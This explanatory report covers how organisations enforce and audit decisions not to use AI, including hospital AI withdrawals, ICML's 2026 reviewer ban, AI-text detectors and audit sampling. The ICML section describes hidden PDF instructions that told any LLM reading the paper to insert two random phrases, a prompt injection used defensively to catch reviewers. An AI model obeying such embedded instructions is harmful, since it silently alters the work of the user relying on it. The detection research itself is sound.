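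The main weakness of built-in barriers is that their effect may not last after they are removed. In the antibiotic trial in Boston and Los Angeles, the written-justification prompt was the measure most like a barrier, and most of its effect disappeared within a year of its removal. A barrier stays in place until somebody removes it, whereas teaching has to start again with every new employee. But an administrator can remove a barrier with a single change to the software, and may do so by accident. In two of the Dutch hospitals, part of the catheter programme ended because the wards moved.

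### Hospitals that switched off clinical AI

Some hospitals have had to make a similar decision about AI. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. COVID-19 had changed the kinds of patients the hospital was treating and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was producing false alerts. The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI decided to stop using it (Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, 2021).

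This withdrawal was well documented by the standards of most AI decisions, because the letter gives the date, the decision-maker and a reason. But the reason was tied to the pandemic, so it might no longer have applied once the pandemic ended. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the same model on Michigan patients admitted before COVID-19. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A manager in 2023 who knew only the pandemic-related reason might have thought it safe to turn the model back on.

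The reason could also stop applying because the product improved. Epic released a reworked version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The earlier findings do not show how well that version works. A hospital that had recorded only "we do not use Epic's sepsis model" would not know whether its decision covered the new version.

Switching off a hospital-wide alert is more like taking a test off an order form than persuading doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics. Once the committee had switched the alerts off, doctors could no longer receive them and did not have to break a habit. The risk is that the supplier or a later administrator turns the alerts back on. The hospital cannot switch off a chatbot that a doctor consults about a patient on her own phone, so the antibiotic trials are a better guide to her behaviour.

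The Michigan case shows that a hospital can stop using an AI system quickly, but not that such decisions last. No study seems to have followed up withdrawn clinical AI as the Dutch catheter study did for catheters. Such a study would be fairly simple, since hospitals keep records of which software they run.

### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Efforts to reduce low-value care mostly target established habits, while many decisions not to deploy AI are made before any habit has formed. Ramsden and colleagues cite research suggesting that abandoning a practice is often harder than adopting a new one. If that is right, a relapse rate from the antibiotic trials would overstate how often an early decision not to deploy AI would be reversed.

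The two situations are more alike than they seem, however, because an organisation that has never used AI for a task can still employ people who are used to relying on it. The overview by Kien and her co-authors left out reviews of deprescribing, which means taking patients off medicines they already use, because it differs from preventing a treatment from starting. Each antibiotic that a doctor in these trials withheld was also a treatment that never started, but the doctor was in the habit of prescribing it. Similarly, an officer in a police department that never bought Draft One may have used ChatGPT at home for a year before writing her first report at work.

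People may also have less reason to stick to a decision not to use AI than hospital staff had to reduce catheter use. The staff whom van Horrik and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to prevent infections, and this motivation was the main thing that helped. Taking out a line early is also little trouble. An officer who writes reports without AI loses time on every shift and will rarely learn about the errors she avoided. The catheter study is therefore a rather optimistic guide, and antibiotics are probably a better one, because a doctor saves time by giving in to a patient, just as an officer saves time by using AI.

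Peer comparison, the measure that lasted best in the Boston and Los Angeles trial, may be unavailable for many decisions not to use AI. Researchers have to count prescriptions to compare clinicians with their peers, and a police chief who cannot tell which reports ChatGPT helped to write cannot make a similar comparison between officers. A built-in barrier does not need a count, so it could be more useful for AI than it has been in medicine, at least for software that the organisation controls.

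AI refusals also tend to be simpler than efforts to reduce low-value care. Only seven of the 121 trials that Heus and colleagues reviewed set out to stop a practice altogether, because most low-value care is right for some patients. A doctor who avoids antibiotics for colds must still prescribe them for pneumonia, and has to tell the two apart. King County's prosecutors refused every AI-assisted narrative, so officers have no such judgement to make. That should help, but very few of the trials tested anything as absolute. None tested regulation, so they offer no direct evidence on legal bans such as those on facial recognition.

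It is harder to measure whether a rule against using AI is working when AI use is growing everywhere. In the trial where inappropriate care rose by 20% with the programme and by 66% without it, researchers could see that the programme had helped only by comparing it with the control group. Similarly, if breaches of a rule against using AI doubled in a year when use of the same tools tripled elsewhere, the rule would still be having some effect. An organisation that watched only its own staff would probably decide that the rule was useless and drop it.

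The biggest difference is how quickly the reasons for a decision can become outdated. Medical knowledge changes too. *Strategies for de-implementation of low-value care* (Ingvarsson, Hasson and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 7% of best practice becomes low-value care within a year, a rate at which roughly half would be out of date in a decade. But the estimate concerns treatments that lose their value, and a practice on a do-not-do list seldom becomes valuable. Antibiotics, for example, will not start to work on colds. Researchers can therefore treat a lower rate of prescribing five years later as a success without first checking whether the advice is still right.

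Nobody can assume that about AI. An objection based on errors applies to the version that made them, and developers release new versions every few months. Axon appears to have dealt with one of King County's complaints, the missing first draft, within about two years. Other objections do not depend on errors. Amodei's worry about mass surveillance, for instance, grows as AI improves. A follow-up of the King County memo in 2029 would have to test the software on sale at that time as well as check whether officers complied, because a department could be following a rule that no longer had a reason.

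## Tests of whether people obey a ban on using AI

Direct tests of whether people obey a ban on using AI are rare, because breaking one usually leaves nothing that researchers can count. The best-documented test took place in early 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field. The organisers hid instructions in papers that reviewers had agreed to read without AI, then searched the reviews for signs that an AI had followed the instructions.

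### A ban that reviewers had accepted

ICML chooses papers by peer review, in which other researchers report on each submission and recommend whether to accept it. In 2025 it banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The organisers then surveyed past reviewers about the rules for 2026. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Only 74 people answered, but the organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate many reviewers, so they adopted two.

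ICML's stricter policy prohibited LLMs "in any stage of reviewing", except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Its permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

At the start, the organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the organisers co-wrote, describes how the conference reminded people of the rule. The policy appeared on each reviewer's page and on every paper. Reviewers also had to affirm on the review form that they had followed the policy and understood that they could lose their own submissions for breaching it.

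### Two hidden phrases

The test used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted its review into the form would usually submit both phrases without noticing.

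*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reports violations in 795 reviews by 506 people who were under the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews. The test had flagged more than half of the reviews by each of 51 people, so the organisers also deleted their remaining reviews and removed these people from ICML's reviewer pool. ICML requires each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 held this role. ICML rejected their 497 papers.

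The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, but that total included reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs. Kim and colleagues report roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, which makes the rate 1.5%. The test caught a higher share of people, between 4% and 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, who were about 63% of all reviewers.

### Why a false accusation was so unlikely

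An honest reviewer could use both phrases by coincidence. If a review contains eight phrases from the list, those make 28 possible pairs. The organisers could have drawn any of more than 14 billion pairs, so the chance of a match is about 1 in 500 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one match is about 1 in 10,000. Eight is an illustrative number, chosen because it reproduces the organisers' published figure of 0.0001.

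The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false accusation across the whole set of reviews. It matters more here than the error rate for a single review, because even a test that wrongly flagged only one honest review in a thousand could produce 53 false accusations at a conference of this size.

The random draw also protects people with an unusual style. Rao and colleagues rejected tests based on typical LLM wording because someone who naturally writes that way would be accused every time. At ICML, such a reviewer was hardly more likely than anyone else to use, by chance, the two phrases drawn for a particular paper.

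The figure of 0.0001 covers only the chance that the phrases appeared by coincidence. A reviewer could also have repeated them while complaining about the hidden instruction, so a person checked every flagged review. Some reviewers later wrote to the organisers and admitted the violation. The organisers claimed only that these people had used an LLM at some point while composing the review, and did not judge the review's quality or the reviewers' intentions.

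### How much the test missed

The test could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to an LLM and left both phrases in the text. It missed anyone who asked a chatbot to explain a concept, pasted in a draft for polishing, or rewrote the LLM's answer carefully enough. The method was also publicly known for nearly all of the review period.

LLMs also did not always follow the instruction, though most models did so more than 80% of the time in the organisers' trials. Correcting for an 80% success rate would raise the 1.5% figure only to about 1.9%, so the test's inability to detect some forms of use is a much bigger limitation.

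Kim and colleagues tried to measure those in two other ways. In July 2026, they surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously, and 1,311 answered. The survey asked, "Did you use LLM(s) at any point during the ICML 2026 review process?" The question about which policy each person had been under came only near the end, so nobody had to confess directly to breaking a rule. They also ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

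| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the hidden-phrase test flagged | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% of 732 | 91.5% of 425 |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written, among reviewers assigned to a policy at random | 51.8% of 500 | 64.6% of 500 |

The survey figure for the ban is probably too low. The organisers did not invite reviewers they had caught breaking the ban, only about 7% of reviewers answered, and some of those may have falsely denied using an LLM. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award were over-represented, but adjusting for that changed the figure only slightly, to 23.3%.

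Pangram's figure could be too high, because the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) accepted every suggestion the writing tool Grammarly made on 100 human-written reviews. Pangram then classed 11 of them as a mixture of human and AI writing. That rate is too low to account for half of the reviews at ICML, so it seems likely that more than a fifth of reviewers broke the ban in some way.

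### Judging the text alone

Programs such as Pangram look for patterns in the writing, so a conference can use them without any preparation. Saha and colleagues tested five of them on human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier, and on versions that LLMs had written or polished. Pangram recognised 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it labelled as AI-generated 3.1% of the human reviews that an LLM had only polished. Those reviewers would have broken a total ban, but a conference that permits polishing and receives 75,000 reviews could falsely accuse as many as 2,250 reviewers.

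Detectors can also give very different results. Pangram's developer claimed that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from that conference. The one from Pangram's developer classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and the other only 5%, though both detected some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

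Some evidence supports Pangram. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which authors accused an ICLR reviewer of using AI to write a review, and Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. This support is limited because Pangram's developer had put the tool's ICLR results online, and some authors may have seen them before complaining. Older detectors have made clearer mistakes. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that one, Binoculars, flagged as AI-generated six reviews from ICLR conferences held between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

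NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, relied on Pangram for a harsher decision in 2026. People submitting position papers, which argue for a view about the field, had to write the final text substantially themselves and attest that they had done so. The organisers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), mostly because of high Pangram scores. They had first tested the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and all scored below 50%. For another 123 submissions, they gave authors a chance to use earlier drafts to prove that they had complied. The organisers wrote that relying on authors' declarations "is insufficient".

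NeurIPS rejected a far larger share of submissions than ICML, which rejected about 2%, but on weaker evidence. A reviewer at ICML had to explain how two randomly chosen phrases got into the review. An author at NeurIPS had to explain a score, which would be very hard for an honest author who had kept no drafts.

### Asking people to disclose AI use

In 2026, ICLR instead let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it. It used detectors only to flag suspicious papers and reviews, and promised to act only when a senior researcher supervising the process found concrete evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist. A reviewer who used an LLM without disclosing it and removed the obvious mistakes was therefore unlikely to be penalized.

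According to ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. If a review disclosed no AI use, the reviewer may have used none or may have used it without saying so. A blank in the US government's AI inventory is ambiguous in the same way. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use. This should keep authors from forgetting to disclose it, but they can still lie about it.

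A disclosure rule makes it easier than a ban does for reviewers to be honest. A reviewer who admitted to using an LLM under ICML's ban was confessing to misconduct, whereas ICLR's rule required only that admission. But a disclosure rule allows AI use, so it is no use to an organisation that has decided against AI for a task. Since 2023, for example, the US National Institutes of Health has prohibited its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because confidentiality and independent judgement matter even if a reviewer is open about using it.

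### Surveys of people at work

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG (2025) ran a much larger survey that covered workplaces. It reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to CFOtech Australia's *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* (2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

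Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policies, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. That category is much broader than breaking a ban on AI, since it includes acts such as putting sensitive company information into a public chatbot, which an employer might forbid while encouraging other uses of AI. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of those who admitted a breach were probably thinking of general rules on confidentiality.

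It is also unclear whether "almost half" refers to all employees. Melbourne Business School gives the equivalent Australian figure as 48% of employees who use AI. If the worldwide figure also covers only employees who use AI, a little over a quarter of all employees admitted a breach.

People have reasons to under-report breaking a rule, even anonymously. In the Melbourne survey, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own, and people who hide something from their employer may also hide it from a researcher. But employees can also over-report violations if they misunderstand the rules. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wagman, Dearing and Chetty in which workers at a science organisation had inconsistent ideas of what its policy required.

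The ICML survey is smaller but is better evidence about bans, because it was about one task and one written rule, and people answered within months of doing the work. However, its respondents were machine learning researchers, who are probably more tempted to use LLMs than most employees and know better how to use them unnoticed.

### Objections to the ICML test

Reviewers might reasonably object to being secretly tested by an organisation that depends on their goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues argued that enforcing an agreed rule protects trust, since authors had been promised reviews without AI. The test was only partly secret, because the organisers had announced in December 2025 that they planned to use automated tools to detect LLM use, although they did not mention hidden instructions.

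A more practical objection is that such a test soon stops working. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the test but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Saha and colleagues warn that enforcing a ban through detection mainly catches careless people and encourages determined ones to hide their use better. If so, a drop in flagged reviews next year would not show that more reviewers were obeying the ban.

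The penalty is harder to defend. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that the conference might reject every submission by an offending reviewer "regardless of the merit of the submission". Co-authors who had followed every rule lost a paper because of a colleague's review, which they had probably never seen. But 108 of the flagged reviewers were not the nominated reviewer for any active submission, so they lost no paper for the same offence.

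The organisers had few other ways to deter people who review without pay, and ICML had told authors about the risk in advance. Some survey respondents suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. More of the penalty would then fall on the person who broke the rule, although a ban on submissions would also affect future co-authors.

### What a promise achieves

ICML's ban changed reviewers' behaviour. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to accept either policy, placing 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Pangram classed 48.2% of the sampled reviews from the ban group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group. Its mistakes should affect both groups similarly, so the difference of about 13 percentage points is more reliable than either figure.

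Many reviewers also seem to have avoided LLMs because they had agreed not to use them. Of those who reported using no LLM and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed a heavy workload or uncertainty about what the policy allowed.

Besides promising to obey the ban, ICML's reviewers saw reminders on every paper, risked losing their own submissions, and could have read about the hidden instructions online. An employer that announces a ban but never checks compliance has none of these deterrents, so its staff will probably comply less often than the reviewers did, unless they have less to gain from using AI.

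A rule is even weaker when people do not know about it. ICML told area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, that generative AI was "not permitted in any form" in their own work. Yet Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM, and some of the others had avoided LLMs because they were unsure whether the conference allowed them.

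Signed promises are also poor evidence for an auditor. ICML's form required every reviewer to affirm compliance, so the 795 flagged reviews presumably came with the same statement as the compliant ones. An auditor who checked only the forms would have found no violations. Similarly, San Francisco's yearly certificates could miss searches that its police had asked other agencies to run.

King County's prosecutors could ask officers for a similar statement with every report, but they could not easily copy ICML's test, which worked because the organisers supplied the file that a dishonest reviewer would upload. An officer who asks ChatGPT to write a report starts from her own notes, and the prosecutors see only the finished version.

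## What an audit can show about something that was not done

Few organisations can plant a test as ICML did, so an auditor usually has to check a decision not to deploy AI using whatever records exist. How much the auditor can establish from them depends on exactly what the organisation claims.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a police department says, "We do not use AI to write reports." That sentence combines four claims, and each needs its own test.

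| Claim | Test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The department made this decision on the stated date | Read the signed decision and compare it with a dated copy that the department could not have altered | Whether anybody followed it |
| The capability is absent or blocked | Check licences and settings, then try to use the tool from an ordinary officer's account | Other tools; changes to the settings before or after the test |
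| Recorded activity contains no such use | Search the logs, or check a random sample of reports | Anything that never reached the logs |
| No unrecorded use exists elsewhere | Search purchases, network traffic and other agencies' records; interview staff | Use that left no trace in any of them |

A department can pass some of these tests and fail others. In New Orleans, for example, an inspection of the police department's computers would have found no facial recognition software, because officers were sending photos to the state police to run the searches.

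*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out what the auditor and the organisation should settle before reading any records to check a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, but its conditions also suit decisions not to use AI. The police department's sentence includes none of these conditions. A better version would be: "Under version 2 of our policy, no officer used generative AI on department equipment to draft a report filed in 2026."

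The auditor can then find that the evidence contradicts the claim, supports it or leaves it undecidable. One authenticated exception is enough to contradict it, even if other records are missing. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor also needs evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Zhao describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve any email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the firm. If such an email went out and a complete approval log has no entry for it, the claim that the firm followed its policy is false. If the firm lost that hour's approval log while moving its files, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved the email.

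The police department's claim is limited to use "on department equipment." Without those words, an auditor could almost never determine whether the claim was true, because an officer who used ChatGPT on her own phone would leave no record that the department could obtain. The narrower claim is less impressive, but an auditor might be able to support it.

### Why completeness is harder to test than existence

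Financial auditors have faced the same problem for much longer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 1105* separates existence, the claim that recorded transactions happened, from completeness, the claim that the records include everything they should.

To test whether a recorded sale took place, an auditor picks it from the accounts and looks for the customer's order. The same method cannot find a missing sale, because the auditor has no entry to pick. PCAOB's *AS 2315* therefore tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. Shipping documents can reveal goods a company shipped but never recorded as sold, and payments after year-end can reveal purchases it left out.

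An AI usage log is like the sales account in this example. An auditor could read every entry in Draft One's log and learn nothing about officers who used ChatGPT. The equivalent of a shipping document would be a record made for another purpose, such as a network log or an expense claim.

Some transactions have no such second record. A 1986 interpretation, which PCAOB deleted from the standards in 2010, gave the example of casinos and some charities, which receive much of their income in cash. To reduce the risk of unrecorded income far enough, an auditor may need evidence that the organisation's own controls work. AI use on a personal phone is similar, because an auditor who cannot detect it has to assess how well the department prevents it.

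Under the same interpretation, managers' written assurances were not sufficient evidence of completeness, even when combined with a favourable view of the controls. Auditors still ask for them, and the PCAOB says managers should state in writing that there are no unrecorded transactions or undisclosed side agreements. Such a statement is useful mainly because it makes a named person answerable if it is false.

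Nuclear inspectors have more power than most auditors, but they still find it difficult to establish that a country has declared everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, 137 of the countries it inspected had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. According to a June 2026 statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the number of countries with the broader conclusion was still 75, and 63 evaluations were continuing.

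### What "nothing came to our attention" means

An auditor who has done less than a full audit can still report something useful. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers checks of claims other than past financial accounts, including claims that an organisation complied with a policy. Under this standard, an auditor can give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that a department complied with its policy. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states whether they found anything to suggest that it did not comply.

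Auditors giving limited assurance usually report that "nothing came to our attention", according to ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants in Britain. The value of that statement depends almost entirely on how hard the auditor looked. IAASB lets limited assurance range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so one auditor might make the statement after interviewing a police chief and reading the policy, and another after searching a year of network logs.

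ICAEW adds that limited assurance is often weaker outside finance. Auditors reviewing a company's half-year accounts already know the business from the annual audit and can compare the new figures with earlier ones. A company's carbon footprint may exist only in a spreadsheet maintained by one employee, with nothing to compare it against. A claim not to use AI is more like the carbon footprint, because an auditor has little to check it against. ICAEW advises auditors to describe the work they did in plain English, and readers should look for that description before reading the conclusion.

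### What a clean sample supports

If the department files too many reports to check them all, an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the reports break the rule. The chance that *n* randomly chosen reports are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

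If an auditor checks 3,000 reports and finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a violation. The result supports the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, but not the stronger claim that violations never happen. In a department that files 100,000 reports a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 reports with violations.

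This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the check catches only 80% of them, the auditor finds violations at a rate of 0.8*p* and needs 3/(0.8 × 0.001) = 3,750 clean reports to support the same claim.

| Clean reports in a random sample | Upper limit if the check catches every violation | If it catches 80% | If it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |
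| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.0125% | 0.05% |

The detection rate is usually the least certain number in this calculation. For studies that found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them before applying the rule of three. At ICML, the hidden phrases flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban, although more than a fifth of the reviewers who answered a survey admitted using an LLM. If a check for AI-written police reports caught one violation in 20, the auditor would need 60,000 reports with no violations detected to support a claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

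Auditors also have to allow for false alarms. A check that wrongly flags one honest report in 1,000 will flag about three in a sample of 3,000, even if everyone obeyed the rule. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how vets testing whether a herd is free of a disease work out in advance how many positive results they can accept and still conclude that the disease is rarer than a chosen level. An auditor could do the same, but would probably also want to investigate each flagged report, since a single real violation disproves a claim that AI was never used.

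Incomplete logs limit what an audit can show more than a weak check does, and a larger sample does not help. Suppose the department's system holds only 90% of its reports, and a unit that keeps its own files has the other 10%. If an audit samples 3,000 reports from the system and finds none written by AI, this supports the claim that AI wrote fewer than 0.1% of the reports in the system. But AI could have written all the missing reports, so the upper limit for the whole department is about 10%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. If no respondent reports a burglary, that is much stronger evidence that there were none when 99% of the population has answered than when 10% has.

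Rare use is also easy to miss. San Francisco's police admitted six breaches of the facial recognition ban. Suppose those six were among 50,000 case files. A random sample of 3,000 files would miss all six about 69% of the time, even with a perfect check. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read nearly 20,000 files. The claim "below 0.1%" would be true, but residents who were promised a ban would still want to know about the six searches.

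The 2026 cancer study *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for genetic markers that occur in liver tumours but not in healthy tissue. When the analysis accounted for the number of healthy samples and the rarity of each marker, the number of markers with good evidence of absence fell from 981 to 8 on one of its criteria. The other markers may well be absent from healthy tissue, but a small sample would probably have missed them even if they were present.

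Violations may also be concentrated in a few places, so a low overall rate does not show that the rate is low in every unit. The 100 violating reports that a 0.1% limit allows could be every report from one unit, perhaps the one that investigates police shootings.

Concentration causes a further problem if the auditor samples officers and then reads several reports by each, as would often be convenient. An officer who uses AI for one report probably uses it for others, so 20 reports by one person provide less information than 20 by different people. The veterinary guide corrects for this by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of cases from each group and ρ measures how alike cases within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 20 reports from each officer and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the auditor would need 14,400 clean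 reports instead of 3,000 to support "below 0.1%". Reading only 3,000 reports, from 150 officers, would be equivalent to reading 625 independent reports, and the upper limit would rise to about 0.5%. If every officer used AI either always or never, ρ would be 1, the sample would be equivalent to only 150 independent reports, and the limit would be 2%.

An auditor who suspects a particular unit should search it, but also needs a random sample from the whole department. Under AS 1105, auditors cannot project results from hand-picked items to the whole population, so finding nothing in that unit would not establish a rate for the department. The PCAOB also recommends varying the tests from year to year and carrying out some unannounced, which makes it harder for staff to behave well only when they expect to be tested.

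### Fixing a record's date without publishing it

An organisation may want to prove later that it made a decision on a certain date without revealing its reasons now, as when a hospital drops an AI product on confidential legal advice. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file (64 characters under SHA-256, a widely used method). The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to make another file with the same hash.

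The procedure has five steps:

1. The hospital writes down the decision, the reasons and the date in a file, and adds a long random string. Without that string, an outsider who guessed the wording could hash the guess and see whether it matched.
2. It calculates the file's hash.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere it cannot alter later, or asks an independent time-stamping service to sign the hash with the date.
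4. It keeps the file, including the random string, exactly as it was.
5. When a dispute arises, it gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the file existed by the date of publication and nobody has changed it since. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for controlling AI agents, would use time stamps from officially approved European providers, because EU law presumes that records with such stamps are intact. The digital fingerprints in ConductAtlas's archive of company policies serve a similar purpose.

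A matching hash does not prove that the reasons in the file are true, that anyone followed the decision, or that the file's author had the authority to make it. It shows the latest date on which the file could have been written, but not the earliest, so a file that describes a 2024 decision but was hashed in 2026 could have been written in 2026. The hospital could also lose the file or refuse to produce it.

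A company could also cheat less obviously by writing two memos, one refusing a use of AI and one approving it, publishing both hashes, and later revealing whichever memo suited it. Anyone who saw only the revealed memo would find that it matched a published hash. A public register with one numbered entry for each decision would make this harder, because people could ask about the entry whose memo the company never revealed.

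### What tamper-evident logs leave out

The same method can protect a whole log. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later link. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains, anybody who holds a later entry, or a signed copy of the chain's latest hash, can detect the break. But if the organisation holds the only copy, it can rewrite the log and recalculate all the hashes, so an outsider needs to hold a recent hash. Organisations that delete old logs on a schedule need to keep the hashes of what they delete, or nobody can check the rest.

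*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) states this limit, describing its own logging software as local evidence with no public witness. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, provides stronger evidence because many outsiders can compare what they see.

Even a perfectly protected log can be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because its software cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato*, by contrast, promises that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That promise makes sense for decisions that pass through its checkpoint, because the software records each one and a missing entry would break the chain, but it cannot cover actions that bypass the checkpoint.

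Zhao treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity. Hash chains and signatures protect existing entries, but an auditor has to test completeness against a record that the agent does not write. Even then, the auditor cannot rule out events missing from both records. An organisation with a limited budget should probably pay for a second, independent record before paying for better protection of the first.

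### Searching for use that nobody recorded

An auditor can check several sources for unrecorded AI use, but each has gaps. Purchasing records and expense claims can reveal subscriptions that a department has not mentioned. These records do not show free accounts, gifts such as the Palantir software that one city received, or AI features that a supplier adds to a product the department already uses.

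Network logs can show that a computer connected to a chatbot's website. Because the connection is encrypted, they normally don't show what the officer typed. The logs are good evidence if the department bans chatbots altogether, but weak evidence if officers may use one for emails and not for reports. They also miss phones on a mobile network and work that officers do at home.

Interviews with staff can suggest where else to look, but under AS 1105 they are never sufficient evidence by themselves. An anonymous survey is likely to uncover more, and it can show that people are breaking a rule without identifying them.

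If someone uses a forbidden AI tool and leaves no trace, an auditor may learn of it only from a whistleblower. Whether staff come forward depends on whether they know about the rule, care about it and trust the organisation not to punish them. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance, especially when the tool saves everybody time.

Several searches that find nothing are less reassuring if they would all miss the same thing. Purchasing records, network logs and inspections of office computers would each miss an officer with a free chatbot account on her own phone. For San Francisco's facial recognition ban, the useful evidence was in other agencies' files.

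AI providers can see some use that their customers cannot. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that analyses how people use Claude without employees reading the conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups that include enough people. A provider could use a similar method to tell a police department whether conversations on its official account seemed to involve drafting reports.

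The privacy protection would also weaken the audit. If two officers in a department of 500 broke the rule, their conversations would probably form a group too small to appear. A provider that lowered the minimum group size would find them more easily but would come closer to identifying individuals. Any provider would also see only the use of its own products, and would not know that a personal account belonged to an officer.

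### Proposals for outside audits of AI developers

Outsiders know even less about what AI developers do internally, such as whether staff use a model that the company has withheld from the public. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own safety policies. Since those policies include promises not to deploy dangerous models, such a review would partly audit decisions not to deploy.

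In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader audit that covers a whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Auditing one product can mislead because a company may have many versions of a model, some with different safeguards for particular customers. They define four assurance levels and give cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

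| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | About $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
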